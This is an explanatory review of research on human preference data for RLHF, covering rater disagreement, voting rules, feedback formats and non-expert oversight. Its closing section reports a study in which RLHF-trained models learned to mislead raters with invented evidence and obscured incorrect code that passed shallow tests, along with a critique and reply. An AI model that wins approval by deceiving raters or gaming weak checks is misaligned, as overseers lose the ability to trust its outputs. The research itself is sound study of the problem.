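Even when one rater chooses a response quickly, firmly and consistently, another may choose the other response. Most public preference datasets contain only one judgement per pair or a single combined label, so this disagreement is missing from the training data. Researchers who keep each rater's judgement can measure the disagreement, look for its causes and decide how to combine the judgements.

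### Measuring agreement

Two raters will sometimes give the same answer by luck, so the share of matching answers overstates their agreement. Suppose they label 100 responses as harmful or harmless. Both say "harmful" for 10 and "harmless" for 70, and each calls 10 responses harmful that the other calls harmless. They agree 80% of the time. But each uses "harmful" for 20% of the responses, and two people who applied the labels at random at that rate would agree 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

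κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 0 means the raters agreed no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they agreed perfectly. If two raters each label half the responses "harmful" and agree on 80% of them, kappa is 0.6. The same 80% agreement would give a lower kappa if both raters used the label much more or much less often, so it is risky to compare kappas between datasets where a label is not equally common.

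Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In this example, it is 0.38. Unlike basic kappa, it works with any number of raters, allows for missing judgements, and can count ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5.

Agreement between raters of AI responses is low. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa, which counts large differences more heavily, of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. In 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, raters preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

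A low agreement figure can have any of several causes. Some raters may have missed an error, which calls for better checking. The task may also be ambiguous. For example, one HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the server's strengths and the other displays a command prompt, and either could be what the user wanted. Finally, the raters may want different things, in which case clearer instructions won't make them agree.

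Zhang and colleagues took pairs of responses that raters disagreed about in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and sorted them by the likely causes of the disagreement, allowing several per pair. Three of them labelled 50 pairs from each dataset to check how well they agreed. The level of detail was a cause in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses were a cause in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than raters' mistakes.

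The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the raters. Two responses can differ in length, for example, even if the rater chose between them for another reason. The number of splits also doesn't show how often raters have different preferences, because raters can split by mistake. If four raters all prefer the same response but each picks the other by mistake 10% of the time, they will split on 34% of pairs. Asking the same raters again would help to separate these mistakes from lasting differences.

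### From noise to human label variation

Computational linguists used to treat nearly all disagreement between annotators as noise. They assumed that tasks such as marking parts of speech had one correct answer for each item, and they settled disagreements by majority vote. This approach became harder to defend as the field turned to hate speech, emotion and humour. Researchers also found systematic disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another, a judgement they had considered objective.

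In 2022 Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for disagreement that reflects real differences in how people interpret or value something, rather than mistakes such as clicking the wrong button. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) describe how the field first discarded such variation and later used it to improve models. They argue that developers should now preserve it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it represents the range of human values.

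This is a moral position, so a gain or loss in accuracy can't prove or refute it. In practice, Xu and colleagues want developers to publish each rater's judgements and to choose raters who reflect the population the model will serve. Where a system must give one answer, they suggest recording the minority's reasons, as courts do with dissenting opinions. They acknowledge that variation is still hard to distinguish from error.

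If disagreement reflects differences between people, each person's tendencies should persist across items. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, using two datasets in which four people had labelled the same pairs of sentences and explained every label. In one, annotators judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Agreement between any two annotators, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.31 to 0.41.

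The researchers turned each label and explanation into a list of numbers, removed some of the information that came from the sentences themselves, and trained a classifier to identify the annotator. The classifier was right 57% of the time from a single annotation, against 25% by chance. Its accuracy rose to 96% with the average of 50 annotations by the same person, because annotators had consistent habits that were hard to see in a single answer.

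Some of those habits were matters of writing style, such as longer explanations or more frequent use of words like "might", which don't necessarily mean that a person has unusual standards. The study covers only four people per dataset, and none of them judged AI responses. Still, it suggests that researchers looking for lasting differences between raters need many judgements from each person and a record of who made them.

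### Who prefers what in PRISM

Most preference datasets contain little information about the raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants first completed a survey about their background, use of AI and the qualities they considered important in a response. They also wrote instructions for how an AI should behave.

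Kirk and colleagues then asked each person to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the person rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the corresponding score. The team told the models to stay within 50 words to reduce the influence of length. Because the 8,011 conversations are linked to the survey, researchers can compare what people say they want with what they rate highly.

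People in the survey largely agreed that responses should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether an AI should reflect their values, which had an average rating of 54. These stated priorities correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for choosing particular responses.

The ranking of models also depended on who gave the ratings. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the US, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. Some of this could be chance, because rankings based on random samples of 100 participants varied considerably. Some could also be due to topic, because different groups chose somewhat different topics and models did better on some topics than others. But topic doesn't explain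 all of it, since people still disagreed when they asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. In the US sample, groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Groups of 100 white participants chose models that suited the population better on average than those chosen by representative groups, but suited non-white participants less well.

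Even the most popular model in the US had only a 45% chance of being someone's top choice among the responses they saw. With four responses, chance alone would give 25%. The researchers conclude that no single model will satisfy everyone. This seems likely, but the 45% also reflects careless scores and models that gave similar answers, so it doesn't measure how far people's values differ. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all the models date from 2023 or earlier.

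### How one score combines conflicting rankings

A developer who trains a single reward model on everyone's choices has already adopted a way of resolving disagreement. Suppose 51 raters rank three responses A, B, C, and 49 rank them B, C, A. Each rater compares every pair:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 51 to 49 |
| A against C | A wins 51 to 49 |
| B against C | B wins 100 to 0 |

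A wins both of its comparisons, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B first, 0.71 points above A, with A 0.80 points above C. These scores predict that 67% of raters will choose B over A, but only 49% did.

This happens because the fit makes each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual total. B has 149 wins, A has 102 and C has 49. Ranking by total wins is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training orders responses this way if every pair is equally likely to be compared, data are unlimited and the model can give each response any score.

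B is a defensible winner because nobody put it last, while 49 people put A last. Someone who wants a broadly acceptable response might prefer B, but anyone who thinks the majority should decide would prefer A.

The influence of C is harder to defend. Without C, A would have won 51 to 49. Adding C, a slightly worse version of B, made B the winner. Voting theorists would call B and C clones because every rater places them next to each other. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues warn in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that the Borda count is badly vulnerable to clones and that a chatbot may often produce nearly identical responses.

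A single score can also hide how strongly a minority feels, which is one reason researchers have turned to response times. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for college applicants that learns to leave out information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US, because most of its users are well off. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of a response from comparisons alone.

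### Voting rules for AI training

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose the rule for combining judgements openly instead of accepting whichever rule their training formula implies. The choice can decide the result, as in their example where 23 voters rank three options and three well-known voting rules each put a different option first. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule for combining rankings of three or more options must give up some property that seems desirable, but developers can use voting theory to see which properties a given rule gives up.

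One proposal is to have several people rank each set of responses, combine their rankings with a stated rule, and train the reward model on the result. Another is to have a model predict how different people would rate a response, then combine the predictions for a sample that represents everyone affected. Using several raters for every item costs more than using one, and the second method depends on how accurately the model predicts people's ratings.

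The rule for combining ratings also affects whether raters have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two people rate a response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the developer averages the ratings, an honest 3 gives a result of 5, but a 0 lowers it to 4, which is closer to what the third person wants. With the median, the result is 6 either way, so the third person gains nothing by exaggerating.

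Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, also see a use for voting theory but explain why its theorems do not apply directly. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists usually assume that each voter ranks all of them. In RLHF, the possible responses are unlimited, each rater sees only a few, and the raters may not represent the people who will use the system. An election also only has to produce a winner, while RLHF has to produce a reward model that can score responses nobody has judged.

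Some standards for elections therefore have no clear equivalent, such as the rule that an option must win if a majority ranks it first. Others need a new definition. Under Dai and Fleisig's version of unanimity, if everyone in the population prefers one response to another by more than a certain margin, the reward model's scores must also differ by more than that margin, even for responses that no rater saw. Whether a reward model meets this standard depends on both how it combines votes and how well it generalises.

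The same caution applies to the example with A, B and C. A real reward model can't score each response independently, because what it learns from one response changes its scores for others. Training pushes the scores toward the Borda result, but a particular reward model may end up with different scores.

### Weighting raters by confidence

When a question has a correct answer, a developer may want to give more accurate raters more weight. Suppose three raters judge independently and are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. Their majority vote is right 79% of the time, which is less accurate than following the first rater alone. The most accurate rule weights each rater by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is that rater's chance of being right. The weights here are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the first rater outvotes the other two.

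Developers rarely know p, but raters can say how confident they are. The best-known evidence that stating confidence helps comes from a 2010 vision experiment by Bahrami and colleagues, described in *Joint perceptual decision-making*. Two people each saw two very brief displays of six striped patches and decided which display contained a patch with stronger contrast. When they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer. The joint answers were more accurate than individual ones, and *Does interaction matter?* attributes the gain to partners sharing how confident they were. It also cites later work in which always taking the more confident person's answer produced a similar benefit without conversation.

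Confidence is useful only if it correlates with accuracy. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reviews studies in which people kept relying on confidence when it was misleading, and pairs then did worse than individuals.

None of these experiments involved AI responses, but the same problem could easily arise with them. Raters report fewer errors in assertive text, so they may be most confident when they have missed errors. In the closest test on preference data, Kaufmann and colleagues found that raters' stated strength of preference barely improved the reward model. On matters of taste, weighting by confidence would give more influence to people with strong opinions.

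### Discussion before rating

Raters could also talk to one another before they judge, but discussion may make their errors less independent, so that averaging cancels fewer of them. In a study by Navajas and colleagues, *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017; journal version 2018), people answered general-knowledge questions alone and then agreed on answers in small groups. Keeping the groups separate reduced the problem, and averaging the groups' answers gave more accurate results than averaging the individual ones.

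Those questions had known numerical answers, and the participants did not judge AI responses. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses panels of three or four people to judge debates between AI systems, partly because Navajas and colleagues had found that even a minute's discussion helped.

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) had 44 people in the US discuss chatbot responses in eight focus groups, two each for women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. The researchers picked ambiguous conversations generated by a language model. Everyone rated several of these for appropriateness on a 7-point scale, discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator, and rated each one again after the group had talked about it.

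The researchers focused their analysis on the participants' reasons, which they turned into 38 rules, rather than on how the ratings changed. In one conversation, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in the industry made them ineligible for a scholarship. A participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't decide this and sent the user to someone who could. A low rating alone would not have conveyed this reason. The participants' rules emphasised impartiality and not sounding too certain more than the rules that developers had written for Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2.

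The study shows that discussion can produce explanations useful for writing rules. It doesn't establish that discussion made the ratings more accurate, and many of these questions may have no correct rating. If people's ratings had converged, it might have been because they understood each other better or because they just deferred to a persuasive member of the group. A developer could compare these two explanations by having some groups exchange reasons in writing without seeing each other's ratings.

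### Reward models that keep disagreement

A reward model can also represent disagreement by predicting a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. One version predicts an average and a spread, and another predicts the probability of each of several possible scores.

They tested it on a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, with no labels showing which standard applied to which pair. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The version with several possible scores did so for 13.4% when they used the pessimistic end of each range, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. When they used average scores instead,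 it made this mistake for 32.1% of the prompts, more often than the ordinary model. The conflict in these data came from two sets of instructions, so the test is weaker evidence about raters who follow the same instructions and still disagree.

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favoured one response about as strongly when raters had split as when they had agreed. In tests on MultiPref that compared a pair of responses raters had split on with a pair they had agreed on, a Bradley–Terry model's scores identified the split pair 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A model that predicted both an average score and a spread identified it 62% of the time and predicted raters' choices equally well, but it still missed many disagreements. Neither team used its reward models to train a language model, so it is unknown whether the responses would improve.

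Comparisons alone can't determine the spread of scores, just as they can't show whether a close vote comes from similar scores or unreliable raters. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding two coarse labels of how good a response is, and reports better results than earlier methods. Zhang and colleagues' model also used extra information, namely whether raters called a response slightly or significantly better.

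Other methods train several reward models instead of one. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, aim for a set of models that splits between two responses in the same proportion as the raters. If 70% of raters prefer response A to response B, about 70% of the models should score A higher. They prove that a small set can be enough, and the method doesn't require data on who made each choice. But it can't distinguish a 70–30 split caused by careless clicking from one caused by different values, so the set may reproduce mistakes as if they were a minority view.

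*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses raters' identities to give each rater a personal reward model, made by mixing a few shared models in different proportions. These personal models are then candidates for a simulated jury. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses a result that finding the single model with the highest average reward across different types of people may require knowing each rater's type.

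A developer with a good estimate of the disagreement still has to decide what the language model should write. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that methods designed for diversity can still train a model towards one response when several were acceptable. When a prompt is ambiguous, a model could instead ask what the user meant or answer each interpretation. The evaluation method may favour one of these policies. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, an LLM judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification. A developer who relied on that judge would steer the model away from asking, even if its users preferred to be asked.

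## Comparisons of rating scales, rankings and other ways to ask for feedback

Some disagreement between raters comes from the way developers ask for their judgements. A rater who reads the two responses about flat bread could pick one, score each out of 100, mark the sentences that are wrong, or write down what is missing. These elicitation formats take different amounts of time and record different things, and people's preferences can reverse from one format to another. Linguists and researchers who evaluate machine-written text have compared formats for decades by asking people to judge the same material in several of them.

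### Scoring sentences and short texts

In the 1990s, linguists borrowed magnitude estimation from research on loudness and brightness to measure how acceptable a sentence sounds. The participant gives a reference sentence a number, say 100, and scores the others in proportion, so a sentence that sounds half as good gets 50. Ellen Bard, Dan Robertson and Antonella Sorace argued in 1996 that this captures finer distinctions than a fixed scale.

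Later work found little advantage in magnitude estimation. Jon Sprouse showed in 2011 that people's answers fail a basic test of whether they are judging ratios. In 2017 he and Diogo Almeida found that magnitude estimation detected differences between sentences about as well as a seven-point scale, while asking which of two sentences sounded better detected more differences. The 2017 result favours the comparisons used in RLHF, at least for texts that people can take in at a glance.

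In *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018), raters see several systems' texts for the same input side by side and give each an open-ended number, which also ranks the texts. These ratings were significantly more reliable and consistent than those from traditional methods. Given the findings on sentences, the side-by-side display probably helps more than the open-ended numbers.

*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes how the same team used the method to compare 21 systems in a public competition. Crowdworkers saw five texts at a time, and the team combined the partial rankings with a statistical model, so it needed fewer direct comparisons. The team also collected ratings of quality and naturalness separately, which may reduce the halo effect that Hosking and colleagues found.

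Best–worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere developed for consumer research, requires even less of the rater, who sees four items and picks only the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, those choices rank five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C. In 2017 Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad had people judge how positive words and short phrases were, and found that best–worst scaling gave more reliable scores than a rating scale with the same number of judgements. Hahm and colleagues used this format for AI responses, but four responses take far longer to read than four phrases, so it could save less effort there.

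### Marking errors in translations

For several years, the main annual competition in machine translation relied on direct assessment, in which a rater gives each translation a single score from 0 to 100. That score doesn't show what is wrong with the translation. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) instead has professional translators mark each error and record its type and severity. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods, gives an example in which a system translates a Portuguese sentence praising Portugal's food as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese." The annotator marks "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error. With the usual penalties of 5 and 1, the translation loses 6 points.

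In 2021 Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google asked professional translators to use MQM to re-evaluate machine translation systems that crowdworkers had already scored. The ranking changed substantially, and the professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some of this difference came from the annotators' expertise rather than the rating format.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is slow and needs trained experts. In 2024, Tom Kocmi and colleagues introduced Error Span Annotation (ESA), which doesn't require annotators to sort errors by type. They mark each error as minor or major and then give an overall score. In a test on English–German translations, ESA was faster and cheaper than MQM, and its results were about as good.

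Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested two further changes with professional translators. One was clearer instructions, with a tutorial and a description of what each range of scores means. This reduced the average difference between two annotators' scores from 15.9 to 13.4 points out of 100, although each passage took 11% longer. The other was to show several translations of the same passage at once. Ten sources of English–Japanese translations, including a human translator, gave these results:

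| Translations on screen | Time per passage | Difference between two annotators | Difference when one annotator repeats | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 20.0 points | 9.7 points | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 19.0 points | 14.1 points | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 17.0 points | 10.5 points | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 19.0 points | 8.4 points | 1.6 |

Showing annotators three translations together cut annotation time by 31% and made them agree more with each other, though not with their own earlier scores. The researchers expected that noticing a mistake in one translation would help annotators find it in another. But annotators marked fewer errors this way, so they may have saved some of the time by checking less thoroughly.

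The experiment also measured a context effect like those studied in consumer psychology. A translation scored about half a point lower, on average, when a stronger one appeared beside it. This penalty is smaller than most of the gaps between systems, but the top two systems were only 0.6 points apart when annotators saw three translations at a time. Choosing at random which translations appear together spreads the penalty more evenly. The human translation ranked fifth when annotators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four, but the scores around it were so close that this could be chance.

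### Whether the results replicate

A more reliable format helps only if researchers run the evaluation properly. The ReproHum project set out to have different laboratories repeat published human evaluations of language technology. Anya Belz and colleagues reported in 2023 that only 13% of the papers they considered were practical to repeat and had enough information available, even after the team wrote to the authors. They then found flaws in nearly all the experiments they had chosen, and by 2024 in every one. Some researchers had loaded the wrong systems' texts, dropped participants without a set rule, or published numbers that didn't match their data. The repeated evaluations confirmed only some of the original findings.

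These flaws came from how researchers carried out the studies, and no rating scale would have prevented them. They are also a reason to be cautious about single experiments, which make up most of the evidence on judgements of AI responses.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) recommends ways to design MQM studies so that a second study would rank the systems in the same order. It warns that making a ranking more stable could move it further from the true one. For example, if all raters prefer longer responses, their rankings may replicate very well even if those responses are no better.

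### Formats for training data

According to *Bridging the Gap*, feedback in simple formats is easier to collect and train on but contains less information. People find it hard to reduce a complicated text to one score, and scores may not distinguish between two responses of similar quality. Ranking is easier, which may be why developers use it when they need a lot of data.

Rankings also save reading time. Shi (2026) recounts in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* that InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. These pairs are not independent judgements, so the developers put all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step, which reduced overfitting.

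In 2018 Julia Kreutzer and colleagues collected five-star ratings of translations and choices between pairs of them, in one of the few studies to compare the two formats and then train a model. Raters agreed with one another about equally well in both formats, and agreement was highest when ratings were adjusted for how each person used the scale. Ratings were also easier for a reward model to learn from. Training with a reward model based on ratings of only 800 translations raised the translation system's score by more than 1 point on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations.

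Evidence from translation doesn't settle the question for chatbots, because a translation can be checked against its source text. Xu and colleagues argue that comparisons tend to favour assertive responses and that ratings preserve more of the differences between people. Switching to ratings is unlikely to remove the bias towards assertive responses, though, because the raters in Hosking's experiment gave scores and still missed more errors in those responses.

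#### Marking parts of a response

Zeqiu Wu, Yushi Hu and colleagues brought error marking into RLHF in 2023. Raters marked the parts of long answers that were irrelevant, factually wrong or incomplete. The team trained a separate reward model for each kind of problem and rewarded the language model for each sentence or smaller piece of text. People found fewer errors in the resulting answers than in those from a model trained on ordinary comparisons. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the more detailed feedback, because the language model also received rewards more often, which can speed up learning by itself.

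An interface can also draw attention to parts of a response without asking raters to mark anything. In an interface called DxHF, a language model splits both responses into claims and links the ones that correspond. The rater still makes one choice. In a 2025 experiment with 160 people, Shi and colleagues found that DxHF raised accuracy by about 5% on average and added 18 seconds to each choice. It helped most when people were unsure. However, raters may overlook anything the language model leaves out of the claims.

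#### Written reasons

*Bridging the Gap* gives the example of a rater who writes "Misses the ethical concerns" about a summary. From this comment, a developer can learn what is wrong with the summary, which a score of 0.7 would not show. Such comments are hard to turn into training data. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues gave a language model the original summary and the rater's comment, had it write several improved versions, and trained it on the best of them. In 2022 they reported that about 100 written comments were enough to bring a version of GPT-3 close to human performance at summarising. In a larger study the next year, combining comments with comparisons worked better than either alone.

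Asking people for reasons can also affect which response they choose, as it may have done in Bharadwaj's study. So a developer who adds a comment box may change the comparison data.

### Combining several kinds of feedback

The broadest comparison of formats for training did not involve people. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback on ten control tasks, such as making a virtual robot walk:

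- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two clips of behaviour
- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections of imperfect behaviour
- descriptions, which give a value to a whole group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons between two such groups

The researchers trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and then trained agents on the reward models. Descriptions and comparisons between groups generally produced the best agents, and descriptions were also more robust to added noise. But the simulated descriptions were averages of the true reward, which no person could supply so exactly. The researchers also used about 10,000 examples of each kind of feedback, although a person would need much longer to demonstrate a task than to compare two clips.

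Metz and colleagues then averaged the six reward models. The combination matched the best single kind of feedback on one task, but did no better than the average single kind on another. Xu and colleagues cite this work as showing that a mixture can surpass any one format, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The combination also used six times as much feedback as each single reward model, so even matching the best one is weak evidence for mixing formats when the total amount of feedback is fixed. Scheurer's results with comments and comparisons are better evidence, because people wrote the feedback.

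When people can choose how to give feedback, their choice may itself be informative. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot near lava, whose user can either correct its path or switch it off. A robot that takes into account why the user chose one over the other can rule out more wrong guesses about what the user wants. In the paper's simulation, taking the choice into account helped only when the user had a reason for it. Someone who writes a complaint instead of pressing a thumbs-down button may do so because the problem matters more to them, or just because they enjoy writing.

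### Training raters to fit the formula

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make raters' choices follow a developer's formula, rather than changing the formula to fit the raters, as is usual. They used a grid game in which a van collects coins and avoids sheep. All participants first learned how the game awards points, then compared short paths. The researchers tried to get them to judge the paths either by total reward (the points collected along the path) or by regret (how far the path falls short of the best available one).

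One experiment displayed the relevant number beside each path. Another taught people to calculate it, and a follow-up taught them in the van game but tested them in a space game. The last changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while others were asked which path "has better immediate outcomes" or "reflects better decision-making". The table shows the share of choices that each rule predicted, without the change and then with it:

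| Change | Total reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teaching the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teaching it in a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the number requires already knowing the true reward, so it only shows what is possible. Teaching had large effects, but the trained participants also answered a different question, such as which path had the highest score so far, so they were solving a simple arithmetic problem rather than stating a preference. Changing the question took almost no effort and moved people's answers towards total reward, but not towards regret. In a version of the game with random events, changing the question did not significantly affect how well answers fit the intended rule.

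Except in the experiment that displayed the number, each group had only nine or ten people. The statistical tests treated their several hundred choices as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The researchers also excluded many participants for failing checks of understanding or attention, including 33 of 60 in the experiment on questions. In the teaching experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the groups may have differed in more than what they had learned.

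#### Whether this distorts what raters want

An obvious objection is that the method trains people to give preferences that suit the algorithm, whereas RLHF is meant to fit the algorithm to people's own preferences. A rater taught to count only total reward would prefer the car speeding towards a wall to the one that escapes with a scrape. The participants seem to have had similar reservations. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, those taught total reward averaged 4.2 on a seven-point scale, and those taught regret averaged 6.3.

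Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that they are not trying to change what people want, only how people express it. Every algorithm has to assume some link between people's goals and their choices, and if that assumption is wrong, the algorithm learns the wrong goals. They add that no question is neutral, and cite studies by Lauren Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their decisions when they believed an AI would learn from them.

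The answer works well for a game in which everyone has learned the same scoring system, because researchers can check whether the algorithm recovered it. AI responses have no known scoring system to check against. If raters learn to prefer concise responses, a developer can't easily tell whether they are expressing an existing preference more clearly or repeating the instructions. Explaining what a question means seems easier to defend than teaching raters an answer they would otherwise reject. Asking raters whether they agree with the rule, as this study did, is an easy way to notice the difference.

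### Better agreement and better models

In the grid game, choices that fitted the formula better did not always produce a better reward model. Teaching total reward raised the fit by 22 percentage points, yet the reward models trained on those choices did poorly. The researchers think this was because the data contained too few pairs in which one path ended early, and results improved when they added 50 artificial pairs of this kind. Teaching regret in a different game didn't improve the fit, but the resulting reward models led to near-optimal behaviour more often. Metz and colleagues similarly found in simulation that how closely a reward model matched the true reward only weakly predicted how well the trained agent performed.

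Gains in agreement are therefore weak evidence that a format will improve training. RankME, best–worst scaling and contrastive ESA made human judgements more consistent or cheaper, but none of these studies trained a model on those judgements. DxHF made choices more accurate, which is closer to what a developer needs. The improvements in trained language models came from star ratings in translation, marked errors in long answers, and written comments in summarising. All three studies used models that are now old, and only the studies of marked errors and comments directly compared their model with one trained on ordinary comparisons.

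The test used to evaluate feedback formats can also favour one of them. In 2023 Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover used ratings to improve one version of a language model's responses and comparisons to improve another. Judges who compared responses preferred the version based on comparisons, but that advantage disappeared when judges gave scores. A fair test would need a measure that uses neither format, such as the number of factual errors that experts find in the trained models' responses.

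## Experiments in which the rater knows less than the AI system

To study how non-experts judge AI responses, researchers use questions for which experts have supplied the correct answers, on subjects such as surgery or contract law. An AI system answers the questions, and people without the relevant training judge whether it is right. AI safety researchers call this design "sandwiching", because the system ideally knows more than the raters but less than the experts. They use it to test methods of scalable oversight.

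Two biases make such judgements harder. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A rater who trusts a model from the start may therefore look mainly for signs that its answer is right.

### Models that learn to convince raters

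If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, a model trained with RLHF might learn to convince them without becoming more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

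The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. Readers had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases of their own. The table compares their judgements of models before and after RLHF:

| Task and source of the reward | Raters' error rate | Wrong responses that raters accepted |
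|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, automatic reward | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models were right about as often as before, but raters approved their responses 6 to 14 percentage points more often. An error rate of 58.5% is higher than the 50% expected from guessing at random between two answers.

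After RLHF, the reading model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. It also defended the same answer throughout, whereas before RLHF it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Incorrect programs became harder to read, so students relied more on running tests. They wrote only a few tests, and some incorrect programs passed all of them.

Raters did not put in less effort after RLHF. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so readers could check only a small part of each passage. Paid raters working with a long source document often have the same problem.

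#### Faults in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The language model was given only the beginning of the passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, that part lacked the information needed to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

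They then trained a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let both it and the reward model see the whole passage. The new model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text mattered a great deal. They repeated only the version of the experiment that used Chatbot Arena preferences, and they didn't have people judge the new model's answers.

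The original researchers defend their setup in a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source, and that many developers shorten long texts during training.

Given that defence, the reading result shows only what can happen when the reward contains almost no information about the truth, whereas raters can usually check something. Wen and colleagues' comparison supports this narrower interpretation. When they rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled raters much less often.

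The programming result is less affected. The training software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this and related limits explained most of the effect. However, the reward in that experiment was not learned from people. A program earned the reward by passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The researchers chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had written about two simple tests per program. The result therefore shows how a model can exploit superficial checking, though the experiment had only ten raters.

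### Questioning the model

In practice, raters often know that a model is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied whether such raters can still catch its mistakes and whether simple forms of help make them better at it.

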